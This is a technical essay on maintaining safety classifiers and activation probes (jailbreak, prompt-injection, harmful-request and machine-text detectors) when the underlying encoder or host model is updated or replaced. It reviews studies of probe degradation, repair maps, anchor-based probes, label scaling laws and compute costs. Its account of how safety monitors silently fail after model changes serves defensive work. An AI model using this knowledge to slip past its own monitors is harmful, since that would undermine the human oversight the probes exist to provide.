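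Nothing makes two separately trained encoders arrange their features in the same order. In 3,072 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.02, so they are almost perpendicular. An old head used with a new encoder would therefore keep about 2% of the gap between the classes. A new encoder that returns a different number of values is safer in one respect, because the old head then stops with an error.

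### A simulated update

Sahoo and colleagues tried to measure how much change in its embeddings a head can tolerate. They took 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, from Civil Comments, a public collection of reader comments on news sites. They trained one head on embeddings from Qwen-0.6B and another on those from Qwen-4B-Instruct. On unchanged embeddings, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90.

They then simulated updates by disturbing the test embeddings, rescaling them to length 1 and scoring them with the old head. Disturbances with a size parameter σ below 0.01 made little difference, but at σ = 0.028 the AUROC was 0.50. The head's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. Confidence depends on how far the head's sum is from zero, so a disturbance that changes a sum from 3 to −3 reverses the predicted class but leaves the confidence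 at 95%.

Under Gaussian drift, the main one of three disturbances defined in the appendix, a σ of 0.02 shifts an embedding by about 31 degrees. The abstract describes this σ as a shift of about 1 degree, which would make these classifiers very fragile. Gaussian drift adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to each of the 896 numbers in an embedding, so the added noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.60. Since the embedding has length 1 and random noise is nearly perpendicular to it, the angle is about arctan 0.60, or 31 degrees. The angle would be 1 degree only if the noise had a total length of 0.02.

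The other two kinds of drift are much milder at the same σ. Directional drift adds one fixed vector of length σ to every embedding, which shifts the embeddings by about 1 degree at 0.02. Because this adds the same amount to every text's sum, apart from a slight effect of the rescaling, it should leave the ranking and the AUROC almost unchanged. The third kind mixes in a random rotation, with an angle of 1.8 degrees at 0.02 and 13.5 degrees at 0.15, compared with 77 degrees for Gaussian drift at 0.15. Sahoo and colleagues nevertheless report that all three kinds lowered the AUROC to between 0.46 and 0.52 at their largest setting.

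These results and the paper's explanation of the collapse are both hard to reconcile with the equations. The explanation rests on the ratio of signal to noise in the head's sum. The appendix gives a ratio of 2.79 for a σ of 0.02 and treats 3 as the level below which a classifier falls to chance. But at 2.79, noise would change the sign of a typical sum only about 5% of the time. The calculation also omits the head's division of each number by its standard deviation, which could make the noise much larger. Someone would have to rerun the published code to find out what it applied to the embeddings.

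Random noise, even when simulated correctly, is a poor model of an encoder update. A new encoder always gives the same text the same new vector, so a new head can learn to use it. Noise drawn separately for each text destroys information, and retraining the head could recover only part of the loss. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining after every model update, but their Gaussian experiment simulates the kind of damage for which retraining helps least. They caution that real updates may behave differently and list the size of real drift among the unknowns.

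They also conclude that training a model to follow instructions makes toxic and harmless comments harder to separate. But their instruction-tuned model had about seven times as many parameters as their base model, so either the training or the size could explain the result.

### Updates to the same language model

Real updates have given milder and less uniform results. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each to detect one of four things: harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, or unsafe requests among safe ones with similar wording. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways and scored their new activations with the old probes, for 2,520 combinations of model, task, layer, update and training sample.

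Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, hardly affected the probes. Their median AUROC fell by 0.002 to 0.006, and no probe fell below 0.70. Fine-tuning with LoRA affected them much more. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, and 14% of the probes ended below 0.70. With QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantized model, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 54% of cases.

The losses depended on the task as much as on the update. Across all updates, 57% of the results for detecting personal information dropped by at least 0.05, compared with 8% of those for telling unsafe requests from similar safe ones. One reason may be that two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the host to rewrite texts containing personal information, which changed the features the probe relied on. The losses were also larger at strict thresholds. For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by 0.024,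 but the median share caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

Duan's percentages don't predict how often a deployed probe will fail. They come from two models and a few adapters, and they give every layer equal weight, whereas a team would use the layer that works best.

Larger changes to a model can do less harm than these small adapters. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studied four base models and two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples prepared with its R1 model. Tsatsos trained probes on the base models with XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

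The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The old probes' AUROC, which started at 0.88 to 0.93, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the angles alone, possibly because part of the rotation was in directions the probes don't use. The angle between two versions is therefore a poor guide to whether an old probe still works.

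Tsatsos's results are more consistent with Duan's than they first seem. Duan's most stable task used XSTest, as Tsatsos did, and both studies found that the distinction it tests survives fine-tuning. Neither study gives a reason to expect the same for personal information.

The thresholds transferred less well than the rankings. On a second set of prompts, the base-model probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. With the same threshold on the reasoning models, they flagged 38% to 68%, although the AUROC on this set had changed by at most 0.042. A team that moves a probe to a new model version should set its threshold again, even if its AUROC has not fallen.

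Other studies of chat models found similar results. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested probes that tell true statements from false ones in Mistral-7B. On the chat version, probes trained on the base version did about as well as probes trained on the chat version itself, and on some datasets they did more than 4 percentage points better. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) also found that many probes trained on base models still worked on the chat versions, but some did significantly worse, especially for questions about political figures and invented names.

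Fine-tuning can also destroy the distinction itself, and then no rotation of the weights will help. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* examines three language models built as safety classifiers after fine-tuning on harmless data from a new field, something customers might ordinarily do. The worst affected, Granite Guardian, went from refusing 85% of harmful inputs to refusing none. A measure of similarity between its old and new activations, which a pure rotation would have left at 1, fell to zero.

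### Switching to a separately trained model

Developers may also replace a host model with one trained from scratch. Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested this in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Both models have 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, so a probe trained on one accepts the other's activations without raising an error.

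On trivia questions, the transferred probes did no better than chance. On a safety task, where the probes predict whether a reply is safe, they averaged an AUROC of 0.54 over two datasets and both directions of transfer. The results varied widely with the random seed, as expected if any agreement between the old weights and the new activations is accidental.

| Change | AUROC of the unchanged head or probe |
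|---|---|
| Simulated drift with σ = 0.028 (Sahoo and colleagues) | Fell from 0.85–0.90 to 0.50 |
| Quantization (Duan) | Median change of −0.002 to −0.006 |
| LoRA fine-tuning (Duan) | Median change of −0.04 |
| QLoRA fine-tuning (Duan) | Median change of −0.06 |
| Base model to reasoning model (Tsatsos, XSTest) | Changes of −0.011 to +0.010 |
| Base model to chat model (Tsatsos, XSTest) | Changes of −0.006 to +0.027 |
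| Llama to Mistral or the reverse (Bakker and Louizos) | 0.54 on average after the switch |

The collapse that Sahoo and colleagues simulated is therefore more like a switch to an unrelated model than an update to the same one. All the real measurements in the table come from probes on language models, and a dedicated embedding model could behave differently. When a vendor calls two versions of its service incompatible, as Google does, it is in effect warning customers to expect results like those in the last row.

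### Who decides when the encoder changes

A team that hosts its own encoder can stay on one version, but it has to keep the tokenizer, the layer it reads and the rule for combining tokens into one embedding, as well as the weights. A software upgrade can change any of those three, which would change the embedding. When a better encoder appears, the team can run both for a few weeks and switch once the new head has passed its tests. If the new head does badly, the team can go back to the old encoder and head.

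Customers of a hosted embedding service can keep using the old encoder only until the vendor shuts it down. After that, the old head can't score new texts. Some repairs also need the same texts encoded by both versions, and after the shutdown a team can get old embeddings only from its own archive. The team should therefore encode a varied set of texts with both versions while both still run. It can use public texts if its privacy rules forbid keeping users' messages.

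The texts used to compare two versions of an encoder should resemble the classifier's real traffic. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. Their activations matched at all depths on ordinary web text but differed in the later layers on instructions. A team that compared two versions only on web pages could conclude that nothing had changed and then deploy the old head on users' instructions.

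Probe maintainers have the tightest schedule, because users start sending jailbreaks to the new chatbot on its first day and the new probe has to be ready by then. Maintainers inside the company can run their labelled prompts through the new model before release. Outside auditors may get access only after release, so probes that still work after an update are more valuable to them.

### Re-encoding and refitting

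The most dependable repair is to run the stored labelled texts through the new encoder and fit a new head. The team also has to reset the threshold, as with any new head. Refitting lets the head use features that the old encoder didn't have. Most of the compute goes to encoding the texts, and it grows with their number and length.

A team that kept only the running sums A and c can't do this, but it can approximate the result if it has a matrix N that maps old embeddings to new ones. The new sums are then roughly NANᵀ and Nc. This is exact if the new encoder only rotates the old embeddings, but after a real update the translated sums lack information about any features the new encoder added.

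### Mapping new embeddings to old ones

The team can also leave the old head alone and convert the new embeddings into the form it expects. It encodes a set of texts with both versions and looks for the matrix M that minimises

Σ ‖M z_new − z_old‖²

The sum runs over all the texts, and none of them needs a label. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) and *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) both start from this squared error. Their methods were designed for search, where a company may have millions of documents stored as old embeddings and want to find them with queries embedded by a new encoder. According to *When the Bill Falls* (2026), *Drift-Adapter* reports 95% to 99% of the search quality that re-encoding every document would give. *When the Bill Falls* argues that reusing old embeddings only postpones the re-encoding.

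For a linear head, the conversion adds no computation at run time. The head's sum on a converted embedding is w·(M z_new) + b, which equals (Mᵀw)·z_new + b, so the team can store Mᵀw as the head's new weights. If the update was a rotation R, M is the reverse rotation and Mᵀw is Rw, the same weights that refitting would find.

The team also doesn't have to compute M, because least squares gives the same weights if it fits a new head directly to the old head's sums, using the new embeddings as input. Either way, with 3,072-number embeddings, the team needs more than 3,072 texts, or a penalty on large weights, to get a stable answer.

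A new head trained to imitate the old one also copies its mistakes and outdated rules. Even if a better encoder makes a new kind of jailbreak easy to separate from other text, the new head won't benefit until someone labels examples of it.

For updates to the same model, imitation may be enough. Duan fitted maps of this kind for 216 combinations of model, task, layer and update. In 111 of them, the old probe had lost enough accuracy to need repair, and the map repaired every one. The criterion for success was lenient, requiring only that the map recover half of the lost AUROC or bring it above 0.70, but typical results were much better. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, from 0.855 before the update.

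When Duan shuffled the pairs, so that each new activation was matched with the old activation of a different text, the maps made the probes worse. The repairs therefore depended on a real correspondence between the two versions. Duan didn't test maps between separately trained models, where the correspondence is likely to be weaker.

### Heads that use angles to reference texts

Bakker and Louizos avoid the problem by giving the probe different inputs from the start. They choose a few hundred reference texts, called anchors, and run them through the host model. For each new text, they measure the angle between its activations u and each anchor's activations v:

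angle = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖))

With 300 anchors, the probe receives 300 angles. Rotating u and v together does not change the angle between them, so an anchor-based probe would work unchanged after a rotation. The number of angles also stays at 300 if the new model has more or wider layers. Moving the probe to a new model only requires running the anchors through that model once.

In a test with six models, the researchers trained probes to predict whether another safety model would judge a host model's reply unsafe. On the host they were trained on, the anchor-based probes had AUROCs of 0.949 and 0.875 on two datasets, slightly below ordinary probes. On a new host, without any labels from it, they scored 0.864 and 0.836, whereas an ordinary probe transferred between Llama and Mistral would have been nearly useless.

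Transferred probes can fail without any obvious warning. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred safety probes scored only 0.575 and 0.669. In a separate task, predicting whether a model would solve a mathematics problem, transferred probes scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS, while probes trained on it scored about 0.78. This gap shows that the activations contained information that the transferred probes failed to extract.

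Bakker and Louizos also fine-tuned two Qwen models to refuse harmful requests and compared old anchor activations with new ones. Running the anchors through the updated model sometimes improved the probes and sometimes made them worse. It would have restored every angle if fine-tuning had only rotated the activations, so real updates do more than the rotation example shows.

### Training the new encoder to stay compatible

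The developer of a new encoder can try to keep the old head usable, for example by adding the head's errors on the new embeddings to the encoder's usual training loss. *When the Bill Falls* points out that such methods require control over the encoder's training. This rules them out for customers of an embedding service and for most teams that download an open encoder.

A chatbot company could add a training penalty to keep a new model compatible with its existing probes. But those probes are small classifiers that take little compute to retrain, and a penalty strong enough to protect ten of them might limit improvements to the model, which is the company's main product. Compatibility makes more sense for a vendor with thousands of customers, each of whom would otherwise have to re-encode an archive.

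### Which labels remain valid

Labels describe the text, so they remain valid when the encoder is replaced. If reviewers labelled a comment toxic or a prompt a jailbreak attempt, the team can reuse that label with the new embedding. The same is true of an abstract labelled human-written for a machine-text detector.

Labels that describe the host model's behaviour can become wrong when the host is replaced. Suppose a probe predicts whether a prompt will get a harmful answer out of the chatbot. A jailbreak that worked on last year's model may fail on its successor, so the same prompt would need a different label. The team has to run the prompts through the new host and relabel them based on its answers.

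Probes on replies fall between these cases. A team can run an archived harmful reply through the new host and record the activations, and the label is still correct for that text. But the new host would probably have written something else, so a probe trained only on the archive would have input drift from its first day. In a small test by Duan, fine-tuning the host lowered the AUROC of probes on replies by 0.08 and that of probes on prompts by 0.03.

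Examples of harmful replies can be hard to get from a safer model. When Bakker and Louizos collected replies from three newer models, only 1.0% to 4.8% of those to one set of prompts were unsafe. At 1%, a team would have to collect about 10,000 replies to find 100 harmful ones. The team can shorten the search by using prompts known to jailbreak the new model, but the probe may then learn to recognise those jailbreaks and miss harmful replies that arise in other ways.

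## Whether a new head can recover the lost accuracy

Refitting a head on valid labels restores a classifier's accuracy only if the embeddings contain the information needed to classify the new texts. A team can usually check this by comparing a new head with a fine-tuned copy of the same encoder.

### The fresh-head test

1. Label: reviewers label a few thousand recent texts. The team splits them into training and test sets, keeping all copies of one jailbreak in the same set.
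2. Refit: the team fits a fresh head to the frozen embeddings of the new training texts and the stored older ones.
3. Fine-tune: it trains all the weights of a copy of the same encoder on exactly the same labels.
4. Calibrate: it sets the threshold of every detector, including the old head, to the same FPR on recent harmless texts that none of them trained on.
5. Compare: it measures the share of new attacks that each detector catches in the test set.

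The numbers in this table are invented, but they cover the main outcomes.

| Old head, new threshold | Fresh head | Fine-tuned encoder | Likely cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 94% | 94% | The old threshold no longer suited the scores |
| 70% | 93% | 94% | The old head's weights |
| 70% | 76% | 94% | The features, or the way the head combines tokens |
| 70% | 76% | 77% | Too few labels, unreliable labels, or a task that needs a larger model |

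A team that gets the third result should try another layer and another way of pooling tokens before replacing the encoder. Changing the pooling alone fixed Google's probes on long prompts.

A small gap between the two detectors may be due to chance. With 500 attacks in the test set, the difference between catching 93% and 94% of them is five attacks. The team should look at the attacks that only one detector catches. If the fine-tuned encoder catches 15 that the fresh head misses, and the fresh head catches 10 that the encoder misses, chance could easily explain the gap.

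Fitting the head several times, with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 of the new labels, also helps. If accuracy is still improving at 2,000, the embeddings may be fine and the head may only need more examples.

### When the old weights are at fault

Networks often learn more than their final layer uses. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, demonstrated this with Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto separate backgrounds. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matched the bird, with waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. A network trained on these pictures was right only 73.8% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network's worst result was 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on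 grey backgrounds. The first network could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

The researchers then retrained only the last layer, on a small set of pictures in which the background didn't predict the bird. On standard tests of this problem, this matched or outperformed the best existing methods, which take far more computation.

A jailbreak detector can have the same fault if nearly all the long prompts in its training data were jailbreaks. The head may then treat length as a sign of attack and flag harmless users who paste in long documents. A new head trained with some long harmless prompts can put less weight on length and more on other features.

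Retraining the last layer can also fail. In another experiment, each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label in every training picture, a new head couldn't separate cars from trucks with high accuracy. A new head could do so when the digit was misleading in 1% of the pictures, so a few exceptions in the training data were enough for the network to learn the harder feature.

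Kirichenko and colleagues got significantly better results when they refitted the head on held-out data than when they reused the network's training data. A team that fine-tuned its encoder before freezing it should therefore refit the head on texts the encoder hasn't trained on.

Piet and colleagues' experiment with 2023 jailbreaks in effect tested a new head on text. With human labels, the head did as well as the fine-tuned detector. The evidence on machine-written text is less direct, because Nakajima and Mizuno restored their detectors by retraining whole transformers.

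In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained heads on a frozen encoder to separate human answers from those of five open language models. A support vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, was trained on Llama-2-13B's output and had an AUROC of 0.992 on that model's text but 0.818 on text by Llama-3.1-8B. A random forest trained on TinyLlama's output scored 1.000 on TinyLlama's text and 0.812 on Llama-3.1-8B's. The embeddings could separate human text from that of a generator the head had trained on, which favours refitting the head after a new release. But the study used only 200 answers per generator in each dataset, and no generator had more than 13 billion parameters.

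### How many labels a new head needs

A head that fails with 1,000 labels might succeed with 100,000. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, tried to predict whether more labels would help. They trained probes on 20 base models, which are language models not yet trained as chatbots. The models came from five families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used ten amounts of data, from 32 labels to one million.

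They tested two probe designs. The last-token probe is a logistic regression on one layer's activations at the final token. The all-layer probe, from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reads every layer and scores every token.

Wu and Wei built six datasets because probes on many public ones are nearly perfect after 32 labels, which leaves little to measure. The tasks are to detect false statements, an assistant's agreement with false claims, policy violations, harmful requests, harmful requests inside jailbreaks, and harmful requests inside injected text. Every example has a twin that differs only in the words that decide the label. For example, the true statement "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" has a false twin with "United States Marine Corps" instead. In the jailbreak set, both twins sit inside the same jailbreak, so the probe can't succeed by recognising the jailbreak and has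 to judge the request.

The error E is 1 − AUROC, so 0.5 is chance. The first law gives the lowest error a probe reaches on a model of a given size:

E(N) = A·N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions. A is the error at one billion parameters, and α sets how quickly the error falls as the model grows. The second law adds the number of labels, D:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N))·B/(B + D√N)

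The constant B sets how many labels the probe needs. With no labels, the fraction B/(B + D√N) is 1 and the error is 0.5. As the number of labels D grows, the fraction approaches 0 and the error approaches the floor E(N). The error is halfway between 0.5 and E(N) when D = B/√N, so larger models need fewer labels to reach that point.

For the all-layer probe on true and false statements, the values for the Qwen2.5 models are A = 0.15, α = 0.22 and B = 3,400. With N = 7, the floor is 0.15 × 7^(−0.22), or 0.098. With 1,000 labels, D√N is about 2,646, so the fraction is 3,400/(3,400 + 2,646), or 0.56. The error is then 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.56, or about 0.32.

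| Labels | Predicted error | Predicted AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| No limit | 0.098 | 0.902 |

If this probe performed badly after 1,000 labels, collecting 9,000 more would help a great deal, but going from 100,000 to a million would lower the error by less than 0.005. Retraining this head cannot bring the error below its floor. Even with unlimited labels, the probe, which is meant to rank false statements above true ones, would rank a random false statement below a random true one about 10% of the time.

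A larger host model lowers the error floor, but slowly. With α = 0.22, the model has to be about 23 times as large to halve the floor. In the newer Qwen3.5 family, each doubling in size multiplies the error by 0.76, so a model about six times as large would be enough.

A team can also use the law to compare adding labels with moving to a larger model. In one example, the predicted error for a 7-billion-parameter model with up to 10,000 labels was 0.14, and the target was 0.13. The law predicted that reaching the target would take 14,900 labels on that model, or 7,230 on the 14-billion-parameter one. Most people who maintain probes can't choose the host model, but they can use the estimate to decide whether to keep labelling.

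### How far to trust the predictions

On the 70 measurements behind the example, the second law had a root-mean-square error of 0.030 and a maximum error of 0.115. The law fits the 7-billion-parameter model poorly. That model's own learning curve reaches the halfway point at about 2,100 labels, while B/√N gives about 1,300. Using 2,100 instead raises the predicted error at 1,000 labels from 0.32 to 0.37.

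Wu and Wei fitted the laws to a family's smaller models and predicted the floor for the next size up. Their predictions were within 0.02 of the measured floor in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest models came within 0.02 in 54%. For whole learning curves, the laws were within 0.02 only 47% of the time. They are therefore less reliable for predicting how much a few hundred labels will help, which a team facing a new attack most needs to know, than for predicting the floor.

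The constants also change with the task and the model family. On the same true-or-false task, B was 400 for Qwen3.5 and 3,400 for Qwen2.5. On harmful requests, the law's predictions were off by as much as 0.12. A team would have to fit its own constants on a few small models before relying on the law.

Wu and Wei didn't measure drift over time. They built the training and test texts for each task in the same way, although the true-or-false test includes kinds of fact missing from the training set, such as given names. They also didn't fine-tune any model for comparison, so their floor applies to a particular kind of head, not to what the same model could do after fine-tuning.

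The main results come from base models, but deployed probes are usually applied to chat models. In a smaller test on the same true-or-false task, with 100,000 labels each, last-token probes on the Qwen2.5 chat models had 60% to 87% of the error of those on the base models. For this family at least, the error floors measured on base models are probably too high for chat models.

### Trying other heads before blaming the encoder

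A head with too many weights for the available labels can perform poorly even when the features are good. On Qwen2.5-7B, the all-layer probe has 100,352 weights and the last-token probe has 3,584. Wu and Wei found that the last-token probe did better with few labels at every model size, by up to 0.28 AUROC. The all-layer probe overtook it at 10,000 labels on the three largest models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. A team that tried only the all-layer probe on 500 new jailbreaks could wrongly conclude that the host's activations don't contain the information needed to detect them.

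The error also depended on which layer the head read. The best single layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the model. With 100,000 labels, using that layer instead of the last one lowered the error by 0.018 on the largest Qwen2.5 model and by about 0.085 on the two smallest.

With 10,000 labels, learned weights over the last 64 tokens also lowered the error by 0.025 to 0.046 compared with reading the last token alone, but with 100 labels the last token alone was better. Both results come from the true-or-false task, and detecting harmful passages in long prompts may need a different kind of pooling.

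Replacing the linear head with small neural networks lowered the AUROC slightly, by 0.001 to 0.004 on average, even with a million labels. Ayub and Majumdar, however, found that a random forest did much better than logistic regression at detecting prompt injections. The encoders, tasks and types of non-linear head all differed, so at least one non-linear head is worth trying on any new encoder.

### Frozen and fine-tuned detectors on shifted data

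The fresh-head test compares detectors on the kind of text that the team has just labelled. It is a separate matter how they will do on the next change in the traffic. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several detectors on the same 694 prompts and then tested them, without retraining, on three sets from other sources:

- **Broad shift:** harmful requests mixed with ordinary instructions.
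- **Look-alikes:** prompt injections mixed with harmless prompts that contain suspicious words such as "ignore".
- **Standard injections:** a larger benchmark of injections and harmless prompts, without deliberate look-alikes.

The simplest detector was a logistic regression on counts of words and word pairs, with rarer ones given more weight. Another used logistic regression on embeddings from BGE-small, a frozen general-purpose encoder. The researchers also fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and DeBERTa-base. Each cell below gives the macro-F1, which is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, followed by the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate.

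| Test set | Word counts | Head on frozen BGE | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Fine-tuned DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 0.60, 28% | 0.83, 51% | 0.95, 55% | 0.93, 74% |
| Broad shift | 0.50, 11% | 0.72, 19% | 0.75, 44% | 0.75, 34% |
| Look-alikes | 0.81, 23% | 0.61, 1% | 0.64, 11% | 0.73, 35% |
| Standard injections | 0.67, 4% | 0.72, 6% | 0.64, 10% | 0.64, 10% |

The fine-tuned encoders clearly outperformed the frozen one on prompts from the training sources, even though they had fewer than 700 training examples. Part of that lead may be due to size, since the frozen encoder, BGE-small, is smaller than the two that were fine-tuned. A fair test of freezing would compare frozen and fine-tuned versions of the same encoder.

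The word-count detector had the best macro-F1 on the look-alikes. Akinrele and Gowda think this benchmark contains strong word patterns that simple counts can pick up. Those patterns weren't the phrases typical of attacks. Adding hand-written flags for such phrases lowered the detector's macro-F1 on this set from 0.81 to 0.62, presumably because harmless look-alikes set off the flags too.

DeBERTa still caught more look-alike attacks than the word-count classifier at a 1% false positive rate, but its 35% catch rate is unstable. It varied by about 19 points between training splits, and the set has 339 harmless prompts, so a 1% rate allows three false flags. The set from the training sources has only 40, so a 1% rate allows none.

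Some of the apparent loss came from thresholds. On the standard injections, RoBERTa had a higher AUROC than word counts (0.84 against 0.74) but a lower macro-F1. The researchers had set each threshold using prompts from the training sources and kept it fixed. RoBERTa's threshold no longer suited its scores, and a new one might have recovered part of the macro-F1 without any retraining. A new threshold wouldn't have fixed the frozen BGE head's performance on the look-alikes, where its AUROC was only 0.65.

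That BGE result could mean that the embeddings don't separate look-alikes from attacks, or only that the head had never trained on look-alikes. Akinrele and Gowda didn't refit any detector on the shifted data, so they can't tell which explanation is right. Training a new head with a few hundred labelled look-alikes would probably settle it.

### Whether fine-tuning damages the features

Even if the fine-tuned encoder does better in the fresh-head test, it may do worse on later traffic. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared full fine-tuning with training only a head on frozen features, using ten image datasets, in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. On images like the training ones, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy and the head 83%. On images from a different source or style, fine-tuning averaged 59% and the head 66%.

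Suppose each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is their sum. A pretrained encoder computes z = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the head multiplies z by a weight v. x₂ is 0 in every training example, so the data contain no information about how x₂ affects the output.

If the team freezes the encoder, training sets v to 1. The output is then x₁ + x₂, which is also correct for inputs that were not in the training data.

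With full fine-tuning, v starts at 0 and training changes v and b₁ together until v·b₁ = 1. The gradient for b₂ has x₂ as a factor, and x₂ is 0 in the training data, so b₂ stays at 1. If the steps are very small, training ends with v at about 0.79 and b₁ at about 1.27. The detector is still right on every training example, but a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 gets an output of 0.79 instead of 1. This happens because fine-tuning increased the feature's value only for familiar inputs, and the head adjusted to that larger value.

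Kumar and colleagues proposed training the head first and then fine-tuning everything. In the example, the head would reach v = 1 and the training error would be zero, so fine-tuning would leave b₁ unchanged. On the ten image datasets, this method was about 10 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on shifted images and 1 point more accurate on familiar ones. It takes a similar amount of computation, because training the head adds little.

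They found the damage only when the pretrained features were good and the shift was large. When the features were weaker or the new images were very similar to the old ones, full fine-tuning could do better than a frozen encoder on the new images too.

Later studies of text have found smaller effects. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested 21 pretrained language models on eight tasks, with test data from different sources than the training data. A model trained to judge sentiment in film reviews, for example, might be tested on product reviews. Average performance fell by about 20%, but training the head first improved results on the new sources only slightly compared with ordinary fine-tuning. In most of the text classification tasks, models that did better on familiar data also did better on unfamiliar data.

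In Akinrele and Gowda's tests, both fine-tuned encoders caught more attacks at a 1% FPR than the frozen head on all three shifted sets, so these results don't suggest that fine-tuning is simply damaging either. Baidya and colleagues did see one fine-tuned detector fail when their DeBERTa, trained on ChatGPT's answers in one collection of questions, had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.61 on answers from another. ELECTRA, another encoder fine-tuned on the same data, scored between 0.91 and 0.97 there, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the failure.

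They also describe heads on frozen embeddings as much more robust to a change of collection, because the heads' average results on the two collections differed by less than 0.03. However, they appear to have trained and tested those heads within each collection, while DeBERTa was trained on one and tested on the other.

Fine-tuning may do more harm to a model's ability to recognise that a text is unlike its training data, which is separate from its ability to classify the text correctly. As its title states, *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) found that fine-tuning made this recognition worse by distorting features that are not specific to the task. A team that uses its classifier's embeddings to detect unfamiliar inputs may therefore want to keep a copy of the original encoder for that purpose.

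A team can check its own classifier for distortion by leaving one kind of attack out of the training data for both detectors in the fresh-head test. If the fine-tuned encoder does better on the attacks in the training data but worse on the omitted kind, its advantage may not last when the traffic changes again. In that case, training the head first takes little extra compute and is worth trying before giving up on fine-tuning.

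## What each kind of update costs

If a new head and a fine-tuned encoder recover about the same accuracy, the choice between them depends on cost. A classifier has five costs: encoding (running texts through the encoder), training (fitting the weights), labelling (deciding the right answer for each new text), validation (setting the threshold and testing before release) and serving (running the classifier on every request). Freezing the encoder mainly reduces the training cost, which is often the smallest of the five when the encoder is small.

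### Counting operations

By a standard approximation, running a transformer takes two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because the backward pass needs two more to carry the error back through the layers and another two to compute the gradient for each weight. For an encoder with P weights, T tokens of training text and e epochs:

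full fine-tuning ≈ 6PTe

frozen encoder ≈ 2PT, plus the head

The frozen encoder reads each text only once, because the head trains on stored embeddings. Full fine-tuning therefore takes 3e times as many operations.

For example, Nakajima and Mizuno trained each of their detectors, a 125-million-parameter RoBERTa, for four epochs on 3,164 human abstracts and 3,164 machine rewrites, truncated at 512 tokens. If every text reached that limit, T would be about 3.24 million. Full fine-tuning would take 9.7 × 10¹⁵ operations, 12 times the 8.1 × 10¹⁴ needed to encode the texts once. Fitting a logistic regression with 100 passes over the embeddings would add about two billion operations, a few millionths of the encoding total.

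The ratio is larger for later updates. If 500 new texts arrive, a team that fine-tunes on all 6,828 texts needs 1.0 × 10¹⁶ operations, while a team with a frozen encoder needs 6.4 × 10¹³ because it only encodes the new ones. Fine-tuning on the new texts alone would take 7.7 × 10¹⁴ operations but risks catastrophic forgetting. Replaying a sample of old texts alongside the new ones falls somewhere in between.

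The table gives the same calculation for a 3-billion-parameter detector, and for a team that adds 500 texts every week for a year and retrains on the full dataset each time.

| Encoder and job | Full fine-tuning | Frozen encoder | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, first training | 9.7 × 10¹⁵ | 8.1 × 10¹⁴ | 12 |
| 125M, update with 500 new texts | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 6.4 × 10¹³ | 164 |
| 125M, 52 weekly updates | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ | 470 |
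| 3B, first training | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ | 12 |
| 3B, update with 500 new texts | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 164 |
| 3B, 52 weekly updates | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 8.0 × 10¹⁶ | 470 |

This rough approximation leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which add about a tenth for RoBERTa at 512 tokens. It also counts RoBERTa's table of token vectors, which holds nearly a third of the model's weights but is only used for lookups. Both errors affect the two columns about equally, so the ratios are more reliable than the totals.

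### From operations to dollars

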